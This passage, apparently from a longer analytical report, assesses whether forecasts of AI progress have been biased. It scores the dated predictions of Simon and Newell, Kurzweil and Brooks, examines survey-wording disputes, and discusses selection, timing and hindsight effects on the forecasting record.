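A critic could accept all these results and still doubt that forecasters underestimate AI. Benchmarks use tidy tasks with clear answers, and companies train their models to do well on them. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench gives quick feedback on short, separate problems, whereas real AI research involves huge programs and many tasks at once. A high RE-Bench score doesn't show that AI can do a researcher's job. Prieto's results fit this objection, because the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but not on the other indicators.

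Revenue is the best evidence that forecasters underestimated more than benchmark scores. Customers don't pay for test scores, and revenue beat the forecasts of an unusually optimistic group by a wider margin than any benchmark did. The proofs of 2026 partly support the same conclusion, because they solved problems that mathematicians already cared about. But a computer can check a proof, just as it can check a benchmark answer. Neither revenue nor the proofs are much evidence about work where checking is slow or expensive, such as running a household or a taxi service.

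### The dispute over the panel's wording

Critics have also challenged one of the panel's best-known results. Its first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance, but the experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

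These are different quantities, as a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, explained. Somebody who thinks 30% of the panel will choose slow progress should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The Institute accepted the point and changed the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress.

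Another complaint was that the "slow" scenario included a lot of progress, such as robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and that respondents had no slower option. One of the panel's researchers replied that people only had to choose the closest match, so the slow option also covered anything slower, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This reply is a fair defence of the scoring, but calling so much progress "slow" may still have influenced how people answered.

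The dispute affects claims about what experts expect by 2030, but not the panel's errors on LiveCodeBench Pro or METR's measure, because there the panel forecast a score or a number of hours.

### Did forecasters correct themselves?

Some forecasters have underestimated AI progress, but the record is uneven. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran benchmark forecasting contests from 2021 to 2023. In the first, AI did far better on the MATH benchmark than most forecasters had thought likely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress again in the follow-up. Sarma and colleagues report that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters remained too cautious. Steinhardt's forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

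Arguing with each other seems to have helped forecasters less than experience did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament barely changed either side's views about long-term risks, even though participants had incentives to persuade each other.

The accurate benchmark forecasts for 2025 may not show that forecasters corrected their earlier underestimates, because different people made them and they looked only one year ahead instead of two or three. Optimism about AI doesn't seem to explain the respondents' accuracy, since those who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it sooner. The shorter forecast period and the recent scores available to extrapolate from may have mattered more.

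The panel's experts and superforecasters had the same advantages for their 2026 forecasts, but those forecasts were still too low on both LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's measure. They have since raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040, which they rate on a ten-level scale. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

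## How have dated predictions by optimists and sceptics held up?

Most of the dates that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in the 1950s, and Ray Kurzweil in the 1990s, were too early. The sceptic Rodney Brooks has so far been right about robots, but he misjudged language models, and Waymo's taxis came about eight years before the earliest date he gave. The predictions aren't directly comparable, because the optimists mostly predicted what would happen by a certain year and Brooks mostly predicted what wouldn't.

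### Simon and Newell's ten years

Simon and Newell, who were among the founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years. The predictions appeared in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the text of a speech Simon gave in November 1957.

| Prediction for 1967 | Closest event | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be "the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | True about 30 years late |
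| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | A program solved the Robbins problem, which was about 60 years old, in 1996 | Proof about 29 years late, discovery still arguable |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | David Cope's programs imitated Bach, and in 1997 an audience took one piece for real Bach | Probably true by the late 1990s |
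| "Most theories in psychology" will be computer programs or statements about the characteristics of programs | Computer models became influential in the study of thinking | Not true |

None of Simon and Newell's four predictions came true by their ten-year deadline. Chess, the clearest success, took almost 40 years. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, points out that Deep Blue's match wasn't for an official title, though most people considered Kasparov the best player. Sullivan also notes that the program that solved the Robbins problem didn't discover the theorem, since Herbert Robbins had posed it in the 1930s. The same objection applies to the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

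The exact wording of the fourth prediction matters. Conversable Economist (2020) quotes a version that ends at "qualitative statements", which almost any theory in psychology would satisfy. The full version requires statements about computer programs, which most psychologists don't make.

Simon and Newell did have some evidence. With their colleague J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems using heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing promising steps, so that it didn't have to try every possibility. Other programs played a fair game of checkers or learned to distinguish the letters O and A. Simon and Newell expected heuristics to work on much harder problems within a few years, though they warned that there were still very few successful examples. All four predictions depended on that expectation, so the four misses are closer to one large mistake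 than to four separate ones.

### Kurzweil's lists for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made detailed predictions about life in 2009 and 2019. People most often quote his forecast of how much computing $1,000 would buy, but volunteers have scored all his predictions for both years.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked nine volunteers to judge Kurzweil's 172 predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Volunteers from the website Youtopia judged them separately. Slashdot reports how 34 volunteers judged 105 statements about 2019.

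| List and judges | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil scored himself much higher. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he counted 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and another 13 as essentially correct, or 94% in all. Hinesight reports a different count, in which 127 of 147 predictions, or 86%, were correct or essentially correct. Hinesight's author had scored his own organisation's forecasts in a similar way and found 88% correct or essentially correct, so Kurzweil may not be unusually generous to himself.

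Part of the gap comes from vague wording. If Kurzweil predicted that a device would be "common", he may count the prediction as true once people can buy the device, while a volunteer may mark it false because nobody seems to use it. The score also depends on how a judge divides the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the bold claim about intelligent roads false and the easy one about local roads true, which gives a score of 50% for a prediction that most readers would call wrong.

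The 2019 list has the same mixture of easy and hard items. The judges rated its prediction that society would still have an underclass as the most accurate. They all agreed that five statements were false. These were all about virtual reality, such as phone calls that routinely include three-dimensional images, and they failed mainly for the same reason.

The volunteers judged whether each prediction was true, not how its timing was wrong, so their scores don't show how many predictions expected too much too soon. The virtual-reality predictions clearly did. Others on the list came true soon after the predicted date, though not always for Kurzweil's reasons. He had expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019, and for a while in 2020 the pandemic made this roughly true in many countries.

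Some of Kurzweil's readers think he is right about what will happen but about ten years early. If so, most of the 2019 list should be true in 2029. If change instead takes twice as long as he expects, the list should come true around 2039. Scoring the list again in 2029 could help to distinguish these two possibilities.

It is hard to say whether 42% is a good result for the 2009 list. Armstrong thinks even 30% is much better than chance for such specific predictions, but nobody has worked out what score chance would give. Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so we can't test his calibration, but his assessment of his own accuracy was poor.

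### Brooks's three kinds of date

Brooks published his list on 1 January 2018. Brooks's *My Dated Predictions* (2018) starts from the observation that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after the first working demonstration. He used three kinds of date:

- **"No earlier than" a year:** the event will not happen before that year.
- **"By" a year:** the event will have happened by then.
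- **"Not in my lifetime":** the event will not happen before 2050, when Brooks would turn 95.

A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the stated year. Once that year arrives without the event, the prediction is right for good, even if the event never happens. For example, Brooks predicted that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. None did, so he was right, but he later admitted that nobody seemed to be working on one. Simon and Newell's predictions were all "by" predictions, which fail only if the event hasn't happened by the stated date.

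Cautious "no earlier than" dates therefore make it easier to build a good record. Luu, who reviewed the records of several futurists, attributes one perfect score largely to very conservative predictions and to betting against other people's bad ones. Brooks took more risk when he gave both an earliest and a latest year, because the event could happen too early or too late.

These eight predictions cover the main subjects on his driverless-car and AI lists:

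| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | No earlier than 2021 | Arguably overtaken by a few months, when Waymo opened to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020 |
| Such services in 10 major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Right; Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Very likely right; Waymo had 14 in September |
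| A driverless taxi that can pick up and drop off anywhere in its area | No earlier than 2032 | Overtaken, or very nearly, by Waymo in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Right if language models count |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context | In a lab no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Disputed; chatbots have some memory of past conversations |
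| A robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps | In a lab no earlier than 2026, on sale no earlier than 2030 | Right so far |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | In a lab no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | Right so far |

### Was Brooks too optimistic?

In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up "pretty well", but overall he had been "a little too optimistic". He found this ironic because many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

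A "no earlier than" date can't technically be too optimistic. Brooks means that many events now look further away than he expected when he chose the dates. For example, he predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. People called him a pessimist, but the share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He also expected faster progress on a settlement on Mars, robots that help elderly people in and out of bed, and city districts that ban human drivers.

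His verdict is fair for the list as a whole, but it averages errors in opposite directions. He was too optimistic about space travel, electric cars and care robots, and too pessimistic about driverless taxis. He thought reserved lanes and several other ideas would help driverless cars to spread, but these were not taken up, and Waymo succeeded without them.

By January 2023, Brooks (2023) had marked 14 of his predictions as right and only one as too pessimistic. That one was about investors, who learned sooner than he expected to look beyond start-ups offering little more than deep learning (the training of large neural networks).

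### What he missed about language models

Brooks predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers on it. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and language models dominated discussion of AI in 2023. The key paper behind them was published in 2017. Brooks counts this as a success, but says he was lucky with the date and had "no idea" that it would be language models.

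Even that prediction counts as a success only on a generous reading, because it was about something "beyond deep learning" and language models are deep neural networks. In January 2022 Brooks noted two or three candidates but said there was still nothing completely new, because all of them came out of deep learning. Language models don't qualify by that standard either.

His comments after ChatGPT appeared were less accurate. In January 2023 he wrote that language models "may find a niche" but that their novelty would wear off as people found it hard to build real systems with them. He said many people expected the next advance to be "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, but he doubted it would last. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that a year later he warned that another AI winter, a collapse of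 interest and funding, might be "just around the corner".

The winter Brooks warned of did not come. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, and in 2026 a language model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Brooks said only that a winter might come and gave no date, so his warning wasn't strictly a miss, but anyone who had planned around it would have planned badly. By January 2026 he was praising coding assistants as real progress in what he called a narrow field.

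Brooks may be too hard on his own prediction about conversational agents. He says it was too optimistic because language models have no lasting memory beyond the text they are processing. Since 2025, however, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations. This isn't the continuous learning Brooks has in mind, but his prediction required only long-term context and conversation that doesn't easily become repetitive, which some users would say they already have.

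### Is "hemming and hawing" a fair category?

In January 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like something he said would take much longer, but that differ from what companies had promised. The main example is Waymo's San Francisco service. Brooks agreed that it "looks and feels like" the one he didn't expect before 2032, but he did not count it because people can help the cars remotely.

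He was already using this standard in January 2019, well before Waymo's service opened to the public, so he didn't invent it to save the prediction. He wrote then that "driverless" meant that nobody was driving the car, even remotely. Waymo also invites the objection because, according to a column on ArcaMax, its website describes the technology as "always in control from pickup to destination".

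Waymo's remote staff mostly give advice and don't steer. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that cars were believed to need such help every few miles. Waymo's recorded stops for remote assistance in California are about 200 miles apart, but the cars may also get advice without stopping, so the two figures could measure different things.

His complaint about pick-up and drop-off points is more convincing, because the prediction required these to be arbitrary. Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely leaves him right at his door. In August 2026 he described a ride that ended in the wrong place even after he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. A strict judge could treat the prediction as unresolved for this reason, even without considering remote helpers.

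Brooks has also applied his standard unevenly. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he allows services with remote helpers to count towards the 50-city prediction. This makes the prediction easier to prove wrong, though it was very likely to hold anyway. He keeps the stricter reading for his 2032 date, which would otherwise be wrong by about eight years unless he relied on the drop-off points.

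The category usefully records what Waymo achieved, but it is too lenient as a score. Brooks's 2032 date would have misled a taxi driver or city planner who relied on it in 2018, since passengers can already ride across much of San Francisco with nobody in the front seat. The prediction should count as at least a partial miss, because driverless rides arrived sooner than it implied. Kurzweil's "essentially correct" is similarly lenient because it lets the forecaster decide how far an outcome can differ from the prediction before it counts as wrong.

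### Why he dropped the tables

Brooks had promised to review his predictions every January until 2050. In July 2026 he said he would continue the annual reviews but drop the long tables. He explained that few dates were left in the near future and many technologies had gone in directions nobody expected in 2018. He will still mention each remaining prediction when its date comes up.

Before dropping the tables, he settled seven predictions ahead of their 2026 to 2028 dates, which left 19 open, none due before 2030. Settling early was reasonable for the predictions about care and delivery robots, since he knew of no reliable demonstration of either and didn't expect anyone to be selling one by the end of 2027.

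Brooks's 50-city prediction was less certain than he thought. He assumed that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and then need to grow fivefold in 2027. But Compton (2026) reported on 2 September, in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, that the company had reached 14. Some of these services were still opening gradually. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced in October that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now hail a ride.

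Waymo grew 2.8-fold, from five cities to 14. The same growth in 2027 would bring it to about 39, so Brooks will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin. The margin also depends on what counts as a city. Mesa and Chandler, for example, are among the 100 biggest US cities, but most lists include them in Waymo's Phoenix area.

### Does a sceptic about robots deserve trust about software?

Brooks has built robots since the last century, and one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. His doubts about robot hands and household robots come from detailed knowledge of motors, sensors and customers, and they have held up better than most companies' promises.

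Brooks's record on robots is still weak evidence of how well he judges software. Someone who knew nothing about robotics and answered "not for ten years" to every question would have done about as well on the robot predictions so far. To tell good judgement from a habit of doubt, we need cases where progress was fast. Driverless taxis and language models are two, and Brooks was too pessimistic about both.

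In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people confuse the speeds of research, publicity, wide deployment and change in the whole economy. He applies this argument to software too. Although software costs almost nothing to copy, he says it typically takes 20 years or more to spread because businesses are slow to change how they work. For example, the operating system Linux appeared in 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012.

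ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which is an obvious counterexample, although trying a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a company around one. When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always make the mistake of thinking "this time is different". His reply is a good reason to ask for evidence of shorter cycles, but it doesn't show that they have stayed the same length. His argument is more useful for forecasting when AI will change the economy than what AI will be able to do.

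A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that Kurzweil's predictions about software, such as speech recognition and translation, were generally much better than those about hardware and biology. Brooks's record is split the other way, with more success on robots than on language models. Success in one area is a poor reason to trust either forecaster in another, whether Kurzweil on nanotubes or Brooks on language models.

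Brooks made five new predictions in 2025 for the period up to January 2036, and one is about language models. He expects that the key to using them well will be having models that can explain which data led to their answers, and that developers will build mechanisms around them to keep them under control. He gave no probabilities and no measure of success. A much better test of his judgement about software would be a forecast, with a range, of the share of a programmer's or accountant's tasks that AI will do unaided by 2030.

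## Could selective recall or timing make the record look skewed?

Both could skew the record, sometimes in opposite directions. In a young collection of date forecasts, more of the known misses are developments that arrived earlier than forecast, even when the forecasters are perfectly calibrated, because early arrivals are recorded first. In a list of promises whose deadlines have passed, almost all the misses are developments that came late or still haven't happened. The choice of questions and the way people count related misses can skew the record further.

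### Early arrivals come first

Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters make 100 predictions about unrelated events, giving each event a 10% chance of happening within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20.

| Years since the forecasts | Fast misses | Arrived within the range | Slow misses | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |

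Someone who checks the forecasts after ten years finds ten cases where progress came sooner than predicted and none where it came later, and may well conclude that forecasters underestimate progress. Someone who checks the same forecasts after twenty years finds ten of each.

Waiting doesn't solve the problem in a field where people keep making new forecasts. Suppose forecasters made 100 of these predictions in each of 2006, 2011, 2016 and 2021. By the end of 2026, all four sets would have passed their 5-year points, but only the oldest would have reached its 20-year point. The record would contain 40 fast misses and 10 slow ones. If the sets had grown from 100 to 200, 400 and 800 predictions as interest in AI rose, it would contain 150 fast misses and still only 10 slow ones.

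Timing can skew the record for forecasts of dates, such as those in the 2016 survey, where most of the 32 tasks have a 90% date that is still ahead. It doesn't skew the record for forecasts of a quantity on a fixed day. If a forecast gives a range for the price of computing at the end of 2024, errors in either direction become known at the same time.

The 2022 tournament included both kinds of question. Its questions about test scores had fixed dates, but the Mathematical Olympiad question was about when AI would win gold. That question could be scored in 2025 only because AI won so soon. If progress had been slow, it would still be open.

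### Lists of passed deadlines

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a timeline from August 2026, covers 23 well-known people, starting with Alan Turing in 1950, and 22 of them expected too much too soon. The exception is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers couldn't play competent chess and then lost to a program in 1967. The rule for inclusion nearly guarantees this imbalance, because people get onto the list by setting a deadline that passed unmet. Someone who predicted that an event would happen by 2020 doesn't appear if it happened in 2012.

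Keenable describes the list as a sample and labels its weaker cases. One is a forecast by the AI researcher Shane Legg, who gave only his most likely date. Even well-calibrated forecasters will often see such a date pass before the event happens. The list is a fair record of what 23 people got wrong, but readers can't tell from it how often similar forecasters were right or too cautious.

The best-known collection of AI predictions has a similar limit. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions that other researchers had gathered by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to one year, taking the middle of any range or the year given a 50% chance.

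By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed because their dates had passed without human-level AI. All 15 dates were too early, and no date could yet be shown to be too late. Seven predictions gave dates after 2100. If human-level AI arrives before 2050, those seven will be more than 50 years too late, but nobody can count them as errors until it arrives.

Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala consider one common explanation: such dates are near enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off to embarrass the researcher during their career. They say they have only weak evidence that predictors favor this range. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like other people's, but that finding is unreliable because, as AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* explains, the comparison didn't separate experts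 from non-experts.

### Choosing the questions

People who design benchmarks look for tasks that current AI does badly and that a computer can grade, so the first scores are low and have much more room to rise than to fall. Companies then train their models for those tasks. When the scores approach 100%, researchers move on to a harder benchmark. Forecasts about benchmarks therefore concentrate on tasks where progress is likely to be fast. A careful forecaster can allow for this, but one who treats a benchmark as a typical task will predict too little progress.

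Forecasts about physical tasks rarely come with ranges. Only 3 of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey were physical, and most predictions about household robots and driverless cars had no ranges. A count limited to forecasts with ranges will therefore mostly leave out physical tasks, which tilts the record towards cases where AI advanced faster than expected. In a count of broken promises, physical tasks can easily be the majority.

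The average accuracy of a set of forecasts depends on the mix of topics it covers. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) extracted 81 forecasts about the year 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a war novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and other physical technology averaged 0.65. With no change in the forecasters' skill, the overall average would have been about 0.85 if nine in ten forecasts had been about information technology, and about 0.67 if nine in ten had been about physical technology.

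Two choices in the study made the forecasters look too optimistic. Many of the original statements had hedges such as "if sufficient progress is made", but Kott and Perconti rewrote them as plain claims that a technology would be available by 2020. They also published their results two years before that deadline.

The record also leaves out some advances that came sooner than expected. Kott and Perconti point out that their method can't count technologies that arrived without anyone having forecast them, and they consider such failures as serious as false alarms. AI surveys likewise can't record the early arrival of something nobody thought to ask about.

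### How many separate errors are there?

The table shows how often ten independent misses would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, if fast and slow misses were equally likely.

| Split | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 75% |
| 7 to 3 | 34% |
| 8 to 2 | 11% |
| 9 to 1 | 2% |
| 10 to 0 | 0.2% |

If both kinds of miss had an equal chance to appear, an 8 to 2 split could easily be luck, but a 9 to 1 split probably wouldn't be. The chances are rarely equal in a young record. In the example with four equal sets of forecasts, 80% of the misses so far are fast. At that rate, the most likely split among ten misses is eight fast and two slow, and nine or ten would be fast 38% of the time.

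The misses are also seldom independent. Several companies promised robotaxis between 2016 and 2019, and they probably all underestimated how many rare situations a car has to handle. Suppose a list has nine slow misses and one fast one, and this mistake explains seven of the slow ones. If we count those seven as one error, the split is 3 to 1, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 63% of the time. The fast misses in the 2022 tournament aren't independent either.

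Under a rough statistical formula, *n* results with an average correlation of *r* carry about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. Ten misses with an average correlation of 0.3 therefore count as about 2.7 independent misses. Nobody has measured the correlation between AI forecasts, so the formula can only illustrate how quickly correlation reduces the evidence.

Keenable's timeline includes one failed statement per person, for a total of 23. Keenable also publishes a version that includes every failed statement, which brings the total to 44. Counting each person once stops a frequent forecaster such as Elon Musk from dominating the list, but people who work in the same field and read the same papers can still make the same mistake.

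Counting related misses separately exaggerates whichever kind of miss is most common in the list. A list of robotaxi launches would overstate how often progress was slower than forecast, and a list of benchmark scores would overstate how often it was faster.

### What people remember

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to believe they saw it coming. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested whether this bias changes how people remember their own forecasts.

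Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, researchers asked students in Israel to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between about a week and several months after the visits, they asked the same students, without warning, to recall their estimates or work out what they must have been. The students then reported which events they believed had happened.

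For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher chances than they really had. The share was 67% when students recalled their forecasts after about two weeks, and 84% after three to six months. A line fitted to the typical answers implies that a student who had given such an event a 30% chance would remember giving it about 65%, though some points on the line come from five or fewer answers.

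The effect was much weaker for events that hadn't happened. Only 57% of the students mostly remembered giving these events lower chances than they actually gave, which could easily be luck.

Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people start from what they now believe and don't adjust far enough back towards what they believed before. They worry that this stops people from learning, because forecasters who don't remember being surprised see no reason to change their methods. The students' original forecasts had missed some big surprises. As far as the students knew, about 10% of the events they had called impossible happened.

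Later research has confirmed the basic finding. A review by Blank and colleagues treats this distortion of memory as one of the core forms of hindsight bias. It describes a 1977 experiment that found the distortion for facts as well as for political events. People who had just learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia remembered being more confident of that beforehand than they had actually been.

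If AI forecasters remember in the same way, they will forget underestimating progress more readily than overestimating it. A researcher who gave AI a 10% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 may now remember giving it 40%, while one who expected driverless cars by 2020 will probably still remember expecting them. Overestimates would then make up too much of the remembered record.

That is an inference, though, and the experiment gives it only limited support because the participants were students and the subject was diplomacy. Fischhoff and Beyth also note that Nixon's trips were famous for what didn't happen, which may have made the non-events unusually easy to remember.

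Hindsight can also make someone else's forecast look worse than it was. In related experiments, people who knew an outcome overestimated how much others had known beforehand. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance to something that then happened may look foolish, even if 10% was reasonable at the time. None of these experiments shows which way AI forecasts originally leaned, and hindsight bias can't change a published probability.

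People also remember some forecasters and forget others. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used, has only six predictions from before 1980, and those probably had shorter timelines than later ones. It also finds that people who make public statements about AI predict earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys.

The British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the early 1970s, and their answers are better evidence of what the field believed than those six early predictions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that the surveyed researchers were apparently more pessimistic than the six people who made public statements, and not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys. The comparison is rough because Michie seems to have offered no option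 between 20 and 50 years.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reached a similar conclusion in its history of AI forecasts. It places the peak of excitement between 1956 and 1973, but says people often read more hype into the famous predictions of that period than they contain. After about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Someone who knows the period only through Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's predictions will therefore think AI researchers as a whole were more overoptimistic than they were.

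### Do other technology forecasts lean one way?

Studies that score a whole collection of forecasts avoid selective recall of individual cases. One famous collection is a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in a 1967 book, considered "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, puts the share they judged accurate at about 45%.

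Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90–95% of their list of 100 innovations to come true. They wrote that they would probably agree with about that share of the estimates, which could mean several things. Muehlhauser finds a clue in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one, is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the first 100 more likely than that.

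Kahn and Wiener predicted that innovations would arrive by a certain date, and predictions of that kind can't show whether something came sooner than expected. But their list includes the successes, which a list of broken promises would leave out. At least 83 innovations should have arrived and only about 45 did, which is much too large a gap to be luck unless most of the failures had the same cause. Kahn and Wiener did expect too much, though some of their items were vague.

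Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. The economist John Kay notes that someone extending past trends from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in transport, new materials and medicines, but underestimated it in electronics.

Older forecasts show no clear tendency to expect too much or too little change. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. If forecasters had usually expected too much change, the predictions of no change should have been more accurate.

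Two more recent studies measured the errors in years. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time a technology would take as to underestimate it. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found the same balance in a broader set of forecasts, which also covered population, energy and the economy. Mullins checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents, all made at least ten years ahead. About 35% came true within the allowed margin, which for a single date was 30% of the forecast period on either side. Only 16% of the forecasts from RAND's 1964 panel came true within the margin.

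This balance leaves out the forecasts that were furthest from coming true, because an error in years can be measured only once an event has happened. In the example of 100 calibrated forecasts, 50 events happen within ten years, each by its median date. Anyone who looked only at those 50 would think that forecasters always overestimate the time needed. If early and late arrivals are equally common while other events have yet to happen, the full set of forecasts probably expected too much too soon.

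The effect may be modest for the Mullins study, because most of the documents date from the 1960s to the 1980s and many of their target dates were long past by 2018. The two studies together provide little more evidence than one would alone, since Mullins worked on both and they used nearly the same method.

The errors in these collections tended to come from expecting too much, except in computing, where the forecasts were more accurate and Kay's comparison suggests underestimation. AI's records on mathematics and housework differ in a similar way, but most of these forecasts are older than modern AI, so they are only a rough guide.

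### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with a complete list of forecasts, published before anyone knows the outcomes so that nobody can add striking cases or drop dull ones later. Each forecast needs a range and a precise description of what would count as success.

Publishing the method of analysis in advance also helps. Zhang and colleagues did this for their 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. They later switched to a different way of combining the answers, but they reported the results of both methods, and readers could see the change because the original plan was public.

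The questions should also be able to reveal errors in both directions. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 study that listed 18 possible developments in mental health care. Forecasters expected nine of them to occur within 30 years and the other nine not to, and 13 of the 18 forecasts proved right. For AI, organisers could draw tasks at random from an official list of what people do in their jobs. That would include physical work and prevent anyone from picking tasks because they are easy to measure.

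The list has to be long to detect a skew. Suppose slow misses are three times as common as fast ones, at 15% and 5% of forecasts. A tester would need about 30 misses, and so about 150 independent forecasts, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. The 2016 survey had 32 tasks, many of them related. Organisers should also decide which questions to group together before the results come in, because it is tempting afterwards to split up the misses that support one's view and merge the others.

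Finally, the testers have to follow every forecast to the end of its range. They can check sooner by comparing the number of events so far with the number the forecasts implied. Ten years into the example, about 50 of the 100 events should have happened, and a total below 40 or above 60 would suggest a bias. But this check can't show whether the late ends of the ranges were right. If forecasters registered such a set today, with 90% dates 20 years away, the last would fall in December 2046.
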